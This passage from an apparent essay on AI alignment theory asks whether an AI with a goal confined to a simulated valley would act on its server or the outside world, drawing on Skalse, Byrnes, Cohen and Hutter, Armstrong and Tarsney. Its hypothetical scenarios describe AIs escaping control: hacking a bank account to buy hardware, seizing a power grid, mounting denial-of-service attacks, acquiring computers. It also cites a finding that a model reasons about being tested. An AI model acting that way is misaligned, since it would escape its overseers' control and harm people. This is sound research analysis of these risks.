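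The remaining AI takes itself to be an abstract process and cares only about the abstract valley. Suppose its decision procedure *P* is defined as examining a million plans and returning the best one. A faster server would finish *P* sooner by our clocks but give the same answer, and a server that examined a billion plans would be running a different procedure. This AI therefore has no use for our computers. It is the only one of the four for which the proposer's argument works. The commenter's objection describes an AI that has an abstract goal but still takes itself to be a physical program.

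### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse (2019) addressed the same issue in *Two Senses of “Optimizer”* by distinguishing two meanings of the word. In the first sense, an optimizer is a system that solves a computational optimization problem, such as a linear program solver that finds the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its materials. In the second, it is a system that systematically pushes its environment in some direction, as human beings do.

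A system can run an optimization algorithm without pushing its environment in a definite direction, and the reverse is also possible. If someone connects a linear program solver to a simulated environment, there is no reason to expect its outputs to push that environment in any particular direction, unless the connection is especially ingenious. A simple learning agent that keeps a table of how well each action has worked runs no optimization algorithm internally, but it will come to push its environment in a definite direction.

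Skalse criticizes a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that people use as a tool. Bostrom supposes that such software might plan its own search for a solution, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that Bostrom moves from a system that solves problems to one that steers the world without explaining why the first would lead to the second. A solver might organize its internal computation extremely well without choosing its outputs for their effects on people.

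He anticipates the objection that a computer has no sharp boundary, so a solver is just an optimizer whose target is the state of its own machine. In response, he compares a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. These are clearly different systems, and the first may be the better solver.

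A commenter on Skalse's post disagreed, arguing that every solver also optimizes the world. Strictly speaking, a computer doesn't run an algorithm but contains matter arranged so that its changes correspond to the algorithm's steps, and this matter acts on the things around it. Keeping its effects within the intended correspondence is therefore an engineering problem, which classifying the system as a solver doesn't settle. Even if the matter kept to the correspondence perfectly, it might also do other things that nobody intended.

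One commenter asked how a program that looks for the shortest route through a set of cities by making small improvements one at a time could be optimizing the world. It might do so if its feedback came from outside. For example, a learning system's correct answers are stored beyond the intended boundary, and the system might try to reach them. The commenter who held that every solver optimizes the world replied that all feedback is about the real world, because computations can only be run there.

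The response was that running a program always changes something, but optimizing means systematically bringing about a particular state. If the feedback comes from inside the computer, it rewards only states of the computer, so only the computer is optimized.

This seems right about the route-finding program. It has physical parts, but that doesn't show that it selects outputs for their effects on the room. However, a goal isn't abstract just because its feedback comes from inside the computer. The computer's states are physical, and people, power supplies and other machines can affect them. Internal feedback keeps a system from trying to affect things outside the computer only if the system cannot make plans that involve them, or would gain nothing from such plans.

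A further comment describes how a solver might come to act on the outside world. Suppose a powerful solver predicts how long each candidate program will take to give it the answer, then runs the fastest. One candidate might send currents through the computer to make it emit radio waves, use these to contact a nearby wireless router, break into a bank account over the internet, and order extra hardware for someone to deliver and plug in. If the answer would arrive soonest this way, the solver runs that program. Its problem is still abstract, and its goal doesn't concern what anyone does with the solution, but it acts on the physical world because the time it takes to get the answer depends on hardware.

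As a remedy, the same commenter suggested ranking programs by a fixed formula for their speed, as theorists do when they count the steps an algorithm needs. New hardware can't improve a program's score on such a formula. For the bridge builder, this would mean fixing the number of plans it may examine and giving it no credit for finishing early. The builder would then have no reason to want faster machines, though it might still want protection from interruption if it thought of its search as something that could be cut short.

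### What training would have to produce

Every running AI is a program on a physical machine. Which reading fits it depends on how it works out the consequences of its choices. The abstract reading fits if the AI judges each plan by what follows from the valley's rules and treats its own computation as fixed. The physical reading fits if it judges plans by what the server will record, or if it considers how better hardware could improve its decisions.

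Programmers can write a system of the abstract kind by hand, such as a program that tries a fixed list of plans, scores each one by applying *F*, and prints the best. But modern systems mostly get their abilities from training, and the training program doesn't determine what the trained system will pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Skalse and others (2019), introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Developers could write a training objective about the abstract valley and still end up with a model that searches for ways to change the server.

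A commenter on Skalse's post thought this kind of change was likely in many cases. A training procedure can turn a solver into an agent that steers the world, even though a solver generally won't rewrite itself into one. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, might produce a solver early in training and an agent later.

Another commenter tentatively offered a possible example: a system that learns to fill in missing pieces of a fixed set of data, which requires no contact with the world. If the system knows enough about the world and itself, it might work out that it is an AI and that its operations could alter its data through some unintended route, such as radio signals. If it makes predictions in certain ways, it might then start choosing those predictions partly for their effects.

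Developers have only weak control, through rewards, over which kind of goal an AI develops. During a normal run, the server's memory matches the abstract valley at every step, so an AI that wants a bridge in memory and one that wants a bridge in the abstract valley can take the same actions and earn the same reward. To separate them, developers could leave the memory open to editing in some runs and calculate the reward by replaying the AI's building actions on a clean machine. An AI that had edited a bridge directly into the first server's memory would score badly. But the replay is also a physical event, so an AI that wanted a good result on the clean machine would score just as well as one with an abstract goal.

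The AI's view of itself raises a similar difficulty. Training rewards better bridges, and longer thinking tends to produce them. If extra computing power is within reach during training, training will favour an AI that takes it. Developers can keep the extra computing power out of reach, but an AI that has never had the chance to take it may still want it.

The proposal recommends steering AI development towards systems that fit the abstract reading, but neither it nor Skalse's post gives a method for training one. We also lack a test that would confirm that a system has an abstract goal. An AI that ignores an unlocked server might have such a goal, or it might not have noticed the server. The hand-written program that tries a fixed list of plans has no representation of a server, and it would ignore one too.

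## Third view: an agent without a model of the outside cannot plan through it

A hand-written program with a fixed list of plans isn't the only kind of system that would ignore the server. A far more capable AI would ignore it too if it knew only about the valley and chose its actions with a world model *w* that predicts

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *w*(*d*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Since *o*, the state of the outside, doesn't appear in *w*, the AI never compares a plan that works through the outside with one that doesn't. On the second view, the outside can't affect the valley that the AI cares about, whereas here it can, but the AI doesn't know it. The AI might therefore take an interest in the outside later, if it learns more.

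### Algorithm Land and the Real World

Steven Byrnes argued along these lines in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* and in the online discussion that followed. He proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, that would learn to predict missing pieces of data such as everything on the internet. Its world model would have no special entry for itself. It might know from news stories that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it was that project. People who wanted a cure for cancer would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years, and then try the treatment themselves. Byrnes thought that manipulation, self-preservation and the rest of Omohundro's drives were impossible for such a system.

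To explain why, he distinguished "Algorithm Land", which contains variables and functions, from the "Real World", which contains atoms. A running program is always in both, since transistors switch as it sorts a list of numbers. But an event that matters in one may be trivial in the other. An ingenious chess move is physically just another pattern of switching transistors. Using memory chips to send manipulative radio signals would matter a great deal in the Real World but would be a meaningless series of operations in Algorithm Land.

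Byrnes also distinguished two ways a system can come to take useful actions more often than chance. At level 1, the system does no better than chance at first, but it tends to repeat a useful action once it stumbles on one. Evolution works this way in a population of bacteria. At level 2, the system does better than chance from the start because it plans ahead, as people do.

A chess program plans at level 2, but only over chess moves. Byrnes contrasts this with a typical disaster story, in which an AI whose goal is to make the number in some register as large as possible overwrites the register, seizes the power grid to stay on and builds bigger memory chips. Each step works through causes in the Real World, and the whole series is astronomically unlikely to happen by chance. To plan it, an algorithm would need a model of the world and the knowledge that its own operations affect that world.

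The Go program AlphaGo could in principle arrange its stones to spell out a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning. Placing stones is an ordinary move in Go, just as typing in the chat is an ordinary move for the AI in the shooting game. But AlphaGo's model contains only positions and moves, not an opponent who can be frightened, so neither more computing power nor a larger board would lead it to try this.

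One commenter who agreed with Byrnes argued that a superintelligence picked at random from all possible programs probably wouldn't care about atoms or about being unplugged. Unplugging seems simple and natural to us, but most utility functions would contain nothing that corresponds to it. However, nobody will pick a program at random, and people have economic reasons to build systems that model the world and act on it. The commenter expected those systems to be much more dangerous. An AI that runs a factory, for example, has to know about machines and people to do its job. The third view is therefore reassuring mainly about systems with unusual jobs, such as building bridges in a valley with its own physics.

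### Can anyone build an AI that doesn't know about itself?

Byrnes presented his proposal as brainstorming and soon corrected parts of it. He withdrew his claim that any system is self-unaware if it takes an input, performs a deterministic computation and returns an output. His reason for the claim had been that a correct computation gives the same answer wherever it runs. He also conceded that a search for the best predictor of the internet might select one that was aware of itself.

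One critic agreed that an oracle of this kind would probably be safe but thought nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if its model includes those effects, so training may favour systems that model themselves. Byrnes hoped that programmers could label some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then verify that the two never mix. He acknowledged that a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, could still let information about the hardware into the world model.

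Another critic cited *Embedded Agency* (2019), which begins with a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The critic objected that no AI is in Alexei's position, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings exists only in our models. That is true of the hardware, as Byrnes accepted. But an AI plans with its own model, and if that model contains a boundary, its plans will stay inside it. Still, because nothing physical maintains the boundary, an AI that mistakenly believes in one may damage its own hardware without meaning to, and it may also discover the mistake.

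An oracle's answers can affect the world even if nothing else leaks. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle judged on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to make events more predictable, for instance through self-fulfilling prophecies. A self-unaware oracle wouldn't plan this, but if developers kept rewarding it for predictions that came true partly because people read them, training could still reinforce the habit at level 1.

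### Useful accidents

Level 1 can produce strange behaviour even in a chess program. One commenter described how a program like AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves, might learn to shut down other software on its computer:

1. The program explores so many positions early in a game that the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system shuts down other programs to free some up.
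3. The chess program now has room to search further, so it judges positions better and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces the habit of searching widely at the start.

The program never represents the other software. The commenter admitted that AlphaZero itself might not be able to detect the benefit, but said a version whose network directly controlled the search should. Limiting the program's memory would prevent the whole sequence.

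Another commenter told a more extreme story about a program whose only goal is to fill memory with zeros. It models only the memory it can read and write. After setting every bit it can reach to 0, it keeps trying things and stumbles on a security gap that lets it write zeros beyond its allotted memory. Then it stumbles on the network connection and learns to get replies full of zeros. Its requests amount to a denial-of-service attack, which floods other computers with traffic until they can't respond. It then disables the internet, followed by every other electromagnetic channel of communication, and finally produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth.

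The commenter granted that this takes a lot of luck, but replied that evolution is a similarly simple process and has produced very complex results. Some steps need much more luck than others. Finding the security gap is plausible, because the program would get more zeros as soon as it found the gap and would then use it again. It would also have to avoid zeroing its own code or crashing the operating system. Evolution continues after an organism makes a fatal mistake because others survive to reproduce, but a single program couldn't recover from one.

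The difficulty of the network step depends on whether a partly correct message yields extra zeros. Suppose a useful message requires 100 particular bits. If only the complete message yields extra zeros, the program faces 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which would take about 40 trillion years to try at a billion a second. If every correct bit yielded a few more zeros, the program could find the message one bit at a time in at most 200 tries. Real network protocols are probably between these two cases, but much closer to the first.

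Nothing comparable would guide the program through the last steps. To produce lethal radiation, it would have to get equipment built, and no early stage of that work would put another zero in memory. Strong radiation also flips bits in memory chips, which would turn some of the zeros into ones. The story makes a reasonable case that an optimizer with no knowledge of the world could damage other software or clog a network, but ending the world would require either planning or extraordinary luck.

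The repetition that defines level 1 could also come from people. If some prediction systems happen to give answers that make their owners less likely to shut them down, those systems will tend to survive. Byrnes compared this to engineers copying the features they like from one camera to the next, which nobody finds especially worrying. The critic thought the comparison failed because cameras don't learn, and prediction systems might eventually acquire much more general abilities.

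In the valley, the AI might notice that quarrying in a certain rhythm leaves more stone than it should. The rhythm might work by rewriting the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, a hardware fault known as rowhammer. At level 1, the AI would just keep quarrying in that rhythm, while a better learner would look for an explanation.

### Would a learner discover the outside?

In the discussion of the toy-world proposal, one commenter argued that a strong learner might well infer that an outside world exists. To plan in a complicated toy world, an AI has to simulate it and search for simpler models that make planning feasible. One of these models may include both the toy world and our physical world. This model is false of the abstract toy world, which has no server around it, but the AI can test the model only by running a simulation on a physical machine in our world. If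 the model predicts that certain actions will exploit a leak, the AI can try them, and the leak will occur. An AI that cared only about the abstract toy world could therefore come to believe in the server.

A hypothesis's description complexity is the number of bits in the shortest program that expresses it. Learners that prefer simple hypotheses can give a hypothesis of *L* bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The commenter tentatively concluded that a toy world is safe if and only if its description complexity is lower than that of the physical and toy worlds together.

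The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the hypothesis that only the valley exists takes 1,000 bits, and the hypothesis that the valley runs on a server in our world takes 1,400. Before any leaks, the toy-only hypothesis is favoured by 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10¹²⁰ to 1. Now suppose that each leak is an event that the combined hypothesis fully predicts and to which the toy-only hypothesis gives a chance of about one in a million. This costs the toy-only hypothesis 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. After *n* leaks, the totals are

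toy-only: 1,000 + 20*n*  combined: 1,400.

They are level after 20 leaks. After one more, the AI considers the combined hypothesis about a million times as likely as the other.

The commenter's condition held throughout, since the valley alone still takes fewer bits to describe than the valley and our world together. But the AI came to believe in our world anyway. So the condition is not sufficient for safety, unless the toy world leaks too little evidence of our world to outweigh that difference in bits.

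An agent doesn't have to be ignorant of our world to be harmless, either. Adding a short instruction to ignore our world turns a description of both worlds into a description of the toy world alone, so the toy world can't take many more bits to describe than the two together. At worst, the two descriptions are about equally long, because the shortest description of the toy world includes a description of ours. This could in principle be true of a valley copied in detail from a real one. An ideal learner might then suspect that our world exists before it saw any leak, but it could still be harmless if none of its actions affected our world in a way that helped the bridge.

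The count of 20 leaks also assumes that the AI considers only two hypotheses. A third might be that the valley has occasional faults. Suppose this takes 1,030 bits and loses only 5 bits per leak, because it predicts faults but not their timing. The combined hypothesis would then need 74 leaks to match it. If the faults really are random, the combined hypothesis would never match it, because knowing about our world wouldn't help to predict them.

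However, the AI could exploit the outside without understanding much of it. It might hypothesize that something unknown beyond the valley adds stone whenever it quarries in a certain rhythm. This hypothesis might take 1,100 bits to describe and predict every leak of that kind. After five such leaks, it would become more probable than the toy-only hypothesis. The AI could then plan to use the leak, which is already level 2, without knowing about servers or people.

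The arithmetic leaves out the work of finding a hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains that longer hypotheses can take far more computation to learn, because the learner has to test more candidates more often. Its example is a game that rewards the agent only for entering the right password. A four-digit password has 10,000 possibilities and an eight-digit one has 100 million, so doubling the length squares the number. Similarly, the AI may never consider a hypothesis that would easily beat the alternatives if it did.

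The first leaks would also have to be accidents, since an AI that gives our world odds of 1 in 10¹²⁰ has no reason to look for them. Such accidents happen when systems learn on real hardware. For example, one evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers. An AI whose reward came from a person pressing keys wouldn't need an accident to learn about the outside, because every reward would be evidence about that person.

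### Fixing the agent's ontology

One reply to the description-length objection was that programmers could hard-code the agent's ontology, the kinds of things its hypotheses can refer to. If the AI can form hypotheses only about timber, stone, wind and water, it will never form one about a server, however many leaks it encounters. The commenter answered that such an agent would be too weak, because planning with the hard-coded rules alone would take too much computation and intelligence gets its power from searching through possible hypotheses.

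*A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* supports this answer for general-purpose systems. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and the post argues that future AI systems, like AIXI, will need to explore and learn models of the world instead of using predefined ones. But Go programs that were given the rules by their programmers play better than any human. They learn which positions are promising but don't have to learn how stones behave. An agent with a fixed ontology can therefore be very capable when the rules are short and exact.

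The valley is harder to model than Go because simulating wind and water exactly takes a lot of computation, so the AI would need approximations. Its designers could let it search freely among approximations to the valley's own rules and reject any hypothesis that adds something else. It would still be learning, so the commenter's argument doesn't rule this design out. We don't know how capable it would be.

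### What an AI can learn from reading

The AI in the valley would have to discover our world from faults in its own. A language model's training text already describes our world, including its computers and AI companies, but the model still has to infer that some of this text is about itself. Byrnes held that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. People don't automatically know that their minds depend on a physical organ either, and for much of history many believed otherwise. But a model might use descriptions of similar AI systems to form and test the hypothesis that it is one of them.

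Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related proposal in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another online supplement to their book. Some AI researchers have suggested training an AI inside a series of ever larger simulations, so that it would never be sure it had reached the real world and might hold back from seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to recognize the real world anyway. Reality contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing resources than it takes to run the AI. It would also respond to the AI's actions in ways that are hard to fake. For instance, if a superintelligence made a clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades might follow within a day, all reacting to it.

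They also claim that AIs can already tell in many circumstances when someone is testing them. They cite a finding by the evaluation group METR, published in OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, that the model "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changes its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. To reason this way, a model needs some representation of itself as the thing under test and of people who will react to what it does, which is the knowledge Byrnes wanted to keep out.

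We can't tell from "sometimes" how often the model is right, or how often it suspects a test when there is none. The finding also doesn't show that an AI could recognize reality with great confidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. And because GPT-5 had learned from human writing, we can infer little from the finding about an AI that has seen only a simulated valley. But we can no longer assume that general-purpose language models have no idea of their own situation.

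### Systems trained to imitate people

An agent can know about the world without planning to change it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this claim for systems trained to predict what a human would do and then do it. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate humans extremely poorly, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate them well.

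Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, starts from the fact that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about. Part of the system, which they call the subagent, might make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Control over humanity and its resources would help with most goals, so the subagent would seek it.

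Their answer depends on which model the subagent uses to predict the effects of its choices. In Model N, its choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction, and nothing after that computation ends. In Model M, they control a computer on Earth. Both models fit everything the subagent has observed, but N is much simpler, so the subagent is unlikely to take M seriously. A computation might disturb the hardware and affect the outside world directly, but something would have to cause the first disturbance. Engineers work hard to prevent such accidents, and a subagent that believes Model N has no reason to try to cause one.

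Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity, even though a system that predicts people must already know a great deal about Earth, including the computer it runs on. They say this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the subagent also has to know what would happen if the computer did something else, which requires an additional rule connecting each possible action to the state of that particular machine.

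Their reply narrows the gap but does not close it. In the illustrative numbers for the valley, suppose that 300 of the 400 extra bits describe our world and the other 100 connect the AI's actions to it. A system that has already learned about our world to make predictions would only have to make up the other 100, and five leaks of 20 bits each would be enough. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore relies heavily on their claim that leaks almost never happen by accident.

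They also reject the argument that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planning routine, which will then seize power for its own ends. They point out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A routine might compute the keystrokes for ordering a thousand computers by email, but no computers will arrive unless something sends the emails. Developers now often connect language models to tools that send emails, though even then the model's output ought to resemble what a person would send.

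Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, or to other long-term planners. They consider such agents a serious threat. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning on language models after training them to imitate text, so the argument applies only partly to many current systems. It doesn't apply to the AI in the valley if the firm rewards it for sturdy bridges. If the firm trained it to build as a human engineer would, the argument would give us reason to think it won't try to take over the world. It might still take some interest in the power supply, since a human engineer who knew about the server could well ask for a backup generator.

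## Is a restricted domain like a distant future?

The AI that wants a bridge in the simulated valley places no value on the server room, but it won't necessarily leave the server room alone. In *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, Stuart Armstrong writes that an AI with a utility function over a virtual world "doesn't care about our world at all" and wouldn't waste resources exploiting us. His design has other safeguards, so it doesn't depend on that inference alone. A comparison with goals about the distant future shows why the inference doesn't hold in general.

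Suppose another AI has one final goal, that a lighthouse stand on a certain rock in exactly a thousand years. It attaches no value to anything that happens before then. It would still be busy today, because it needs stone, money, a way to stay in operation and some means of stopping other people from building on the rock. The comparison gives the following argument:

1. The lighthouse builder's utility does not depend on the state of the world today.
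2. It acts on today's world anyway, because today's world affects what will stand on the rock in a thousand years.
3. The bridge builder's utility does not depend on the state of the server room.
4. The server room affects what stands in the valley.
5. So the bridge builder has the same kind of reason to act on the server room.

People can treat the present this way too. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes someone whose life goal is to have as many happy days as possible. This person should treat the next few decades mainly as a chance to obtain indefinite life extension, since most of the happy days would come afterwards.

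Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison about space in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another online supplement to their book. People live near the Earth's surface and have no built-in concern for what lies a hundred metres down, but they dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal. They don't eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a lot of it to feed cattle. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about the physical world would still want matter and energy to build and cool its computers. The mining example also shows that a resource's usefulness isn't enough to make people seek it, since our ancestors lived above the same ore for a very long time before anyone knew how to use it.

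### The same calculation in both cases

To choose an action, an agent needs to know what it can still achieve from its present situation. Let *V*₀(*d*, *o*) be the best utility the agent can reach with no steps left, when the domain is in state *d* and the outside is in state *o*. This is just *U*(*d*, *o*), which doesn't depend on *o*. With one step left, the best it can reach is

*V*₁(*d*, *o*) = the maximum over actions *a* of *U*(*f*(*d*, *o*, *a*)),

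where *f* gives the next state of the domain. The next state of the outside doesn't appear because *U* ignores it. But *V*₁ depends on the present state of the outside whenever that state affects the result of the agent's best action.

Suppose the AI has one stone left to lay in the bridge, and its utility is 10 if the bridge is finished and 0 if it isn't. Then *V*₁ is 10 if the server has power and 0 if it doesn't. The AI's prospects therefore depend on the power, even though its utility function treats "on" and "off" alike.

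The calculation for the lighthouse builder is the same, except that it places no value on the whole world at every earlier time. Agents like this are standard in the theory. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions and resources, "the value of a history is the value of its final state", so their agent places no value on any earlier state, even in the regions it cares about most. If it wants a region to end up full of 1s, it doesn't mind the region being full of 0s for a million steps first. If this agent would do anything at all, then an agent can act on states it doesn't value.

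### Preferences about future states

Byrnes argues that convergent instrumental goals come from preferences about future states. An agent with such preferences chooses between plans by how the world will be after it has carried them out, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. For example, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. He is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

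According to Byrnes, how much an agent seeks power depends on how far ahead its goals lie. An agent that cares how the world will be in ten years would almost certainly seek power. One that cares how the world will be in five seconds would seek it much less, especially if it got new preferences every five seconds, and one that cares only about what it is doing right now would not look like a goal-seeker at all. In a later exchange on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, he added that the agent needn't care about one particular date, since preferences about both the years 3000 and 4000 are still purely about future states.

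One commenter objected that preferences about whole histories are also preferences about consequences, and said Alexander Turner had found that they lead to even more power-seeking than preferences about states. The two claims are compatible if most possible preferences about histories give weight to events far in the future, as the same thread suggests. The arguments for power-seeking would then fail only for agents that care about the near term. The discussion of *Foom and doom 2*, a later post by Byrnes, contains the more cautious claim that a goal that isn't just about the distant future may not produce every aspect of instrumental convergence.

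Another commenter asked Byrnes why he emphasized outcomes long after the action rather than outcomes external to the process that chose the action. Byrnes agreed that this mattered too. The bridge builder's goal meets both descriptions, since the bridge is separate from the AI and is supposed to stand after the work is done. We should therefore expect the AI to have convergent instrumental goals. But it may pursue them only inside the valley, since it may find all the stone, tools and time it needs there.

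An AI with a preference about future states can also have a reason to interfere with the people running it, which a rule about present actions would not give it. Armstrong considered an AI that would reason, "I will not attempt to modify myself". He dropped the idea because this would also mean "I will attempt to prevent myself from being modified", which gives the AI preferences about the real world. If the rule covered only the AI's own actions, the AI would have no reason to stop a programmer from changing it.

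### An agent can bypass the server room but not the present

Nothing can affect the year 3000 except through the state of the world in 2999, and so on back to today. The lighthouse builder can therefore act only on a present it doesn't value. The bridge builder, however, can quarry, cut, carry and build in the valley without ever making a plan that involves the server.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has the same asymmetry. Its rules compute every state from the one before, so earlier states always matter to later ones. But an agent that has no use for more resources can ignore a region it doesn't value.

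The closest counterpart to the lighthouse builder's present is therefore the valley's past. The AI fells trees and builds piers because the bridge depends on them, even though it doesn't value trees or half-built piers for their own sake. It can do all this without leaving the simulation. The server room is more like Mars for the lighthouse builder, a place it might find useful but may never need. The five-step argument shows that indifference wouldn't keep the AI out of the server room, but it doesn't show that the AI would gain anything by going in.

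This difference matters less for protecting the server than for acquiring new machines. The AI can avoid making plans about the server, but on the physical reading, every stone it lays is a change in the server's memory, so the AI depends on the server as completely as the lighthouse builder depends on tomorrow. The AI can assume the power will stay on when the supply is reliable, but quarrying faster may not help if the staff are about to switch the server off.

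### A long delay gives investments time to pay off

Suppose the AI can spend three hours gaining access to another computer, which would make its design work 20 percent faster. If the run has ten hours left, it would have seven hours at 1.2 times the original speed, which is worth only 8.4 hours of ordinary work. It does better by starting on the bridge. With *R* hours left, the computer is worth getting only if

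1.2 × (*R* − 3) > *R*,

which means that *R* must be more than 18.

If the AI can repeat this, and each round takes three hours and adds 20 percent to its current speed, it should keep acquiring computers until 18 hours are left. In a two-day run, it would complete ten rounds and then do the equivalent of about 111 hours of ordinary work. In a one-week run, it would complete 50 rounds and do the equivalent of about 164,000 hours, or nearly 19 years. The AI would run out of accessible computers long before the 50th round, but this compounding is why a longer horizon can have such a large effect. With a thousand years, the lighthouse builder would have time to benefit from almost any investment.

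Byrnes remarks that instrumental convergence "doesn't bite very hard if your goals are 15 seconds in the future". An agent with so little time can rarely benefit from acquiring anything. The goal also has to last long enough for the agent to use what it acquires. Byrnes describes an AI that at 4:30 wants as many paperclips as possible in the long term, at 4:31 wants as few as possible, and keeps switching every minute. Its goal at any moment concerns the distant future, but a factory it built at 4:30 would be an obstacle a minute later.

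The relevant time is how long the agent can act outside the simulation, which may differ greatly from the time that passes inside it. A server might simulate a century in the valley in one afternoon, or take a month to simulate one hour of detailed physics. If the AI could pause the valley and keep running, even a very short simulation would leave it plenty of time to act outside. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has a similar freedom, since it decides when to halt. An agent whose goal concerns only one episode lacks this freedom if the episode has a fixed end.

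An agent whose goal concerns a tiny domain can also have a very long time horizon. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website about AI alignment and other subjects, mentions a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The article groups it with agents that want paperclips, diamonds or a flourishing civilization across many galaxies, and says all of them might want to transport matter and energy efficiently. We can infer little about how much the button-pressing agent could use from the size of its domain, because each additional year of pressing may require more energy and better defences.

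A longer run also leaves more time for things to go wrong. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another of their supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer faster plans, other things being equal, partly for this reason. The bridge builder may prefer a quick, adequate bridge to a long campaign for more computers if it can finish early and the firm then saves the result. The lighthouse builder can't shorten its wait, so it has to protect the rock for the full thousand years. Protection can be worthwhile over short periods too, for example if a power cut would destroy the bridge in the next minute and the AI could prevent it with one command.

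### The simulated state may not be physical

Whether the lighthouse will stand on the rock in a thousand years is a physical fact. Changing a record of the year 3000 can't substitute for changing the year itself, because the year isn't something a machine displays. But if the bridge builder's goal is about the abstract valley, step 4 of the argument fails, and the only reason the AI could have for wanting the server is to do its own thinking.

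A physical goal might also leave the AI with no reason to edit the server's memory. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined a world with a logbook that records every event as it happens. An agent with preferences about the book's final contents would, in effect, have preferences about the whole history. Byrnes argued that the agent will hack the logbook if it can, but that if the logbook is perfect and tamper-proof, the agent can get an event into it only by making the event happen, and will look less like a typical goal-seeker.

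The server's memory records only the valley's current state. The commenter doubted that anyone could consistently falsify all the records in our world without being noticed, but a single edit to the server's memory might be enough to put a bridge in the valley. If the memory were impossible to edit from outside the simulation, the AI would have to build the bridge stone by stone. It would still need electricity, so it would still have a reason to keep the server on.

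Some goals sound abstract but depend on physical events. In the later exchange on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a critic of Byrnes suggested that Yudkowsky would describe an agent's utility in terms of which computations in the universe it values, perhaps regardless of where they are. An AI that valued a computation of the valley wouldn't care about any particular server, but it would want some machine to run the valley until the bridge was finished. It would therefore want electricity as a means to its goal, as the lighthouse builder wants stone.

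The comparison with the distant future therefore works best for an AI that wants a bridge in the valley physically running on a server, has weeks or months to act, and can affect the server. If the same valley runs for only a minute, the AI may have reason to prevent an interruption but not to gather computers. If the AI can't affect the server, it has no reason to try to influence the server room, just as the lighthouse builder has no reason to try to influence the past. An AI that takes itself to be an abstract process with a goal about the abstract valley also has no reason to act on the server room, even if the server runs for a thousand years.

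## How strong would the interest in the outside be?

The bridge-building AI may have a reason to care about the server's power supply and still do nothing about it. Three claims about such an agent are easy to run together:

1. Some event outside the domain matters to the agent, because it makes the agent's goal more or less likely to succeed.
2. The agent acts on that event.
3. The agent acts on a scale that harms people.

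An instrumental control incentive means that controlling something would help an agent achieve its goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent will try to control it. Gallow (2024) uses himself as an example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue many ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway.

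The third claim is stronger still. In Thorstad's version, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, many agents would pursue something like power so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people pursue money, but very few seek total control over humanity. An AI could also do serious harm without going that far, for example by taking over a hospital's computers to speed up its design work.

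### What randomly chosen goals favour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some steps are its own choices and others are determined by chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utility functions, and has zero probability of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally.

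In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the wider position, though it may be indifferent if its favourite lottery is available in both. If the wider position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

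Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all choices in a way that predicts what random agents will do. In his proof, an agent facing four possible outcomes can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling that one out, compared with 5/6 from the alternative. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets 1/3 from ruling out another and 1/2 from raising the chance of its favourite. We can't say which choice is more likely without knowing how many of the outcomes the agent would be happy with.

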